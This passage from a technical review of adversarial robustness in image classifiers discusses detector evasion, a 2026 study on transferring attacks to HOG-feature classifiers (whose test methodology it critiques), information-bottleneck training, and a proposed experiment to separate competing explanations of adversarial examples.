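A screening test would also have to withstand attackers who adapt to it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detection methods. He et al. then combined three detectors, but this raised the average length of a successful perturbation on CIFAR-10 only from 0.11 to 0.18. An attacker could similarly search for a perturbation that fools the classifier while keeping the complexity score low.

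Perturbations also transferred between these detectors. Those designed to evade one detector evaded another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair. He et al. suggest this is one reason combining detectors added so little.

### Returning to hand-built features

*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hand-built features had protected older systems from attack. If they had, attacks made on a neural network should do little damage to a classifier that uses such features. The paper used the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides an image into cells and records how strongly edges run in each of a few directions. HOG reduced the 12,288 colour values of each enlarged CIFAR-10 image to between 192 and 1,944 numbers.

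Hsain and colleagues made FGSM and PGD examples on a VGG-16 network and tested them on five kinds of classifier that used HOG features. The four classical classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy under FGSM with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, and between 9% and 42% under PGD. AlexNet, an ordinary neural network, lost 14.4% under FGSM. They conclude that hand-built features provide no inherent defence.

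The larger losses are hard to interpret, because the group tested the classifiers on the same images that they had trained on. Results for one version of HOG show how much this matters:

| Classifier | Training images | New images | Training images after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 26.9% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 42.0% | 41.3% | 27.4% |
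| Kernel support vector machine | 74.3% | 33.4% | 31.0% |

The middle column comes from cross-validation, which tests each classifier on images held back from its training. Three of the classifiers do much better on images they have already seen. The kernel machine's accuracy falls from 74.3% to 31.0% under attack, but its accuracy on new, unaltered images is only 33.4%. Most of the drop could therefore be a failure to recognise altered copies of memorised images, which might also happen with random noise. The study doesn't describe a comparison with noise.

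The linear machine provides the best evidence because it hardly memorizes. It still lost 14.6 percentage points, about a third of its accuracy. This suggests that perturbations made on a neural network can affect hand-built edge features, although a classifier with 41% accuracy on ten classes does not represent a working system well.

The results also call for caution because the group used one dataset and one source network, and didn't repeat its runs. A shallow neural network trained twice on the same kind of HOG features scored 48.5% once and 42.0% the other time. The group also reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.83 between original and adversarial images at a perturbation limit of 8/255. For an image of ordinary brightness, changes that small should leave the similarity above 0.99. Either the figure describes something other than raw pixel values, or the perturbations were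 larger than intended.

Hsain and colleagues also found that FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 comparisons with classical classifiers, which they describe as a reversal of the usual order. But FGSM also transferred better than PGD to AlexNet in the same study, and better than its iterated version in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, so the pattern isn't evidence of anything special about HOG.

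The study counts against the claim that engineers lost a reliable protection when they gave up hand-built features. It also gives little support to the idea that shorter descriptions are safer. The longest version of HOG repeats the edge counts of many cells in several overlapping blocks, so it is redundant in the ordinary sense. Three of the four classical classifiers, including the linear one, were more accurate under attack with this version than with one that doesn't repeat the counts.

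### Training for low-entropy representations

Instead of compressing the input, designers can train the network to compress its own representation. The information bottleneck does this by choosing a representation $Z$ that maximises

$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(Z;X),$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for keeping information about the input. This tests the prediction about succinct features more directly than adversarial training does, since the training method targets the information itself.

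In 2020, Fischer and Alemi reported that a variant of the method withstood PGD better than adversarially trained networks did, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, including Alemi, re-examined such models in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021). They found signs of masked gradients and concluded that earlier work had overestimated the models' robustness.

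The bottleneck may still have some effect despite their conclusion, and later work has continued to develop it. *IB-RAR* (2023) applies the objective to selected intermediate layers. It reports that this improves adversarially trained networks and, without adversarial training, makes networks more robust than ordinary training or other bottleneck methods do. Like the 2020 claims, these results come from the method's own developers. Beating an ordinary network is also a low standard, because ordinary networks have almost no robustness to a strong attack.

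There is a theoretical reason to expect only modest benefits. In the earlier example with two data points, the fragile and robust thresholds give the same representation of the data, so the objective above has the same value for both at every $\beta$. Training may still happen to find the robust threshold, but the penalty on information does not favour it.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

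These tests can't decide between the explanations of adversarial examples, because each changes several things at once. JPEG removes irrelevant detail and duplicate cues together, and adversarial training changes both the features that a network learns and how it arranges them. A better experiment would vary irrelevant inputs, duplicate cues and layer width separately. (The design and predictions that follow are analysis, not published results.)

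An artificial task with ten classes would make this possible. One strong input for each class determines the true class, and the limit on perturbations is too small to reverse it. Networks can then reach the same accuracy without using any other input, and any change in a network's answer is a real error. Researchers would vary three things:

- the number of irrelevant inputs, which take random values whatever the class
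- the number of duplicate cues, each of which weakly predicts the class
- the width of the layer before the class scores, from fewer dimensions than classes to many more.

Very narrow layers might lower accuracy, so only networks that reach a common level, such as 95%, should enter the comparison.

The experiment should use both the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm, because duplicate cues can make a classifier much easier to fool under the first and slightly harder under the second. In a two-class version, suppose that the strong input is $+5$ or $-5$, and that a linear classifier weights each input by the average size of its signal. With the strong input alone, an attacker has to change it by 5. After we add 1,000 weak cues of $\pm0.1$, changing every input by about 0.33 is enough, even though the strong input still clearly shows the true class. But the Euclidean length of the smallest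 successful perturbation rises from 5 to 5.9.

For each setting, researchers would train perhaps 20 networks from different random starting weights. Half would share a training set, and the others would each get a fresh sample. The transfer rate should count only inputs that both networks classified correctly before the attack. To test universality, researchers would compute one vector with a fixed sign, add it to new inputs, and compare its effect with that of random noise of the same length.

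The main accounts make different predictions:

| Account | More irrelevant inputs | More duplicate cues | Wider layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, as in *One Bit Matters* | More vulnerability and more transfer | The same, if the network keeps the extra information | No benefit, and harm if the network keeps more information |
| Shared cues | Little transfer between networks trained on separate samples | More transfer, if the networks use the same cues | Little effect |
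| Interference between features | More vulnerability, but only in narrow layers that keep the irrelevant inputs | More transfer, if the cues lead networks to the same arrangement | Much less vulnerability |
| Feature averaging | Little effect | Little effect, unless different inputs contain different cues | Little effect |

Testing feature averaging requires an extra experimental condition in which each input contains only one of several alternative cues for its class. Feature averaging predicts that as the number of alternative cues grows, smaller perturbations will succeed, and the same perturbations will work across inputs and networks.

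The most informative test of *One Bit Matters* would add irrelevant inputs to two networks with wide layers, each trained on a separate sample. If the networks learn to erase the same bits because their data are similar, adversarial examples should transfer between them more often, which none of the other accounts predicts. If transfer increases only when the networks share a training set, accidental correlations in that set would explain the increase better.

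Universal fooling rates would be most useful to measure in experiments that vary layer width. *One Bit Matters* makes no specific prediction about universality, but it implies that networks with more succinct features should be harder to fool. The geometric argument implies the reverse for universal perturbations, because a narrow layer confines the boundary's normals to fewer directions. If narrowing the layer raised the universal fooling rate at matched accuracy, that would be strong evidence against using succinctness as a general guide to robustness.

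Researchers could then repeat the experiment with photographs by adding a border to each image, as Haldar and colleagues did when they added grey pixels around digits. Random border colours would be irrelevant inputs, and colours that depend on the class would be duplicate cues. If the attacker could change only the border, the object in the photograph would stay the same, so researchers would not have to assume that its true class was unchanged.
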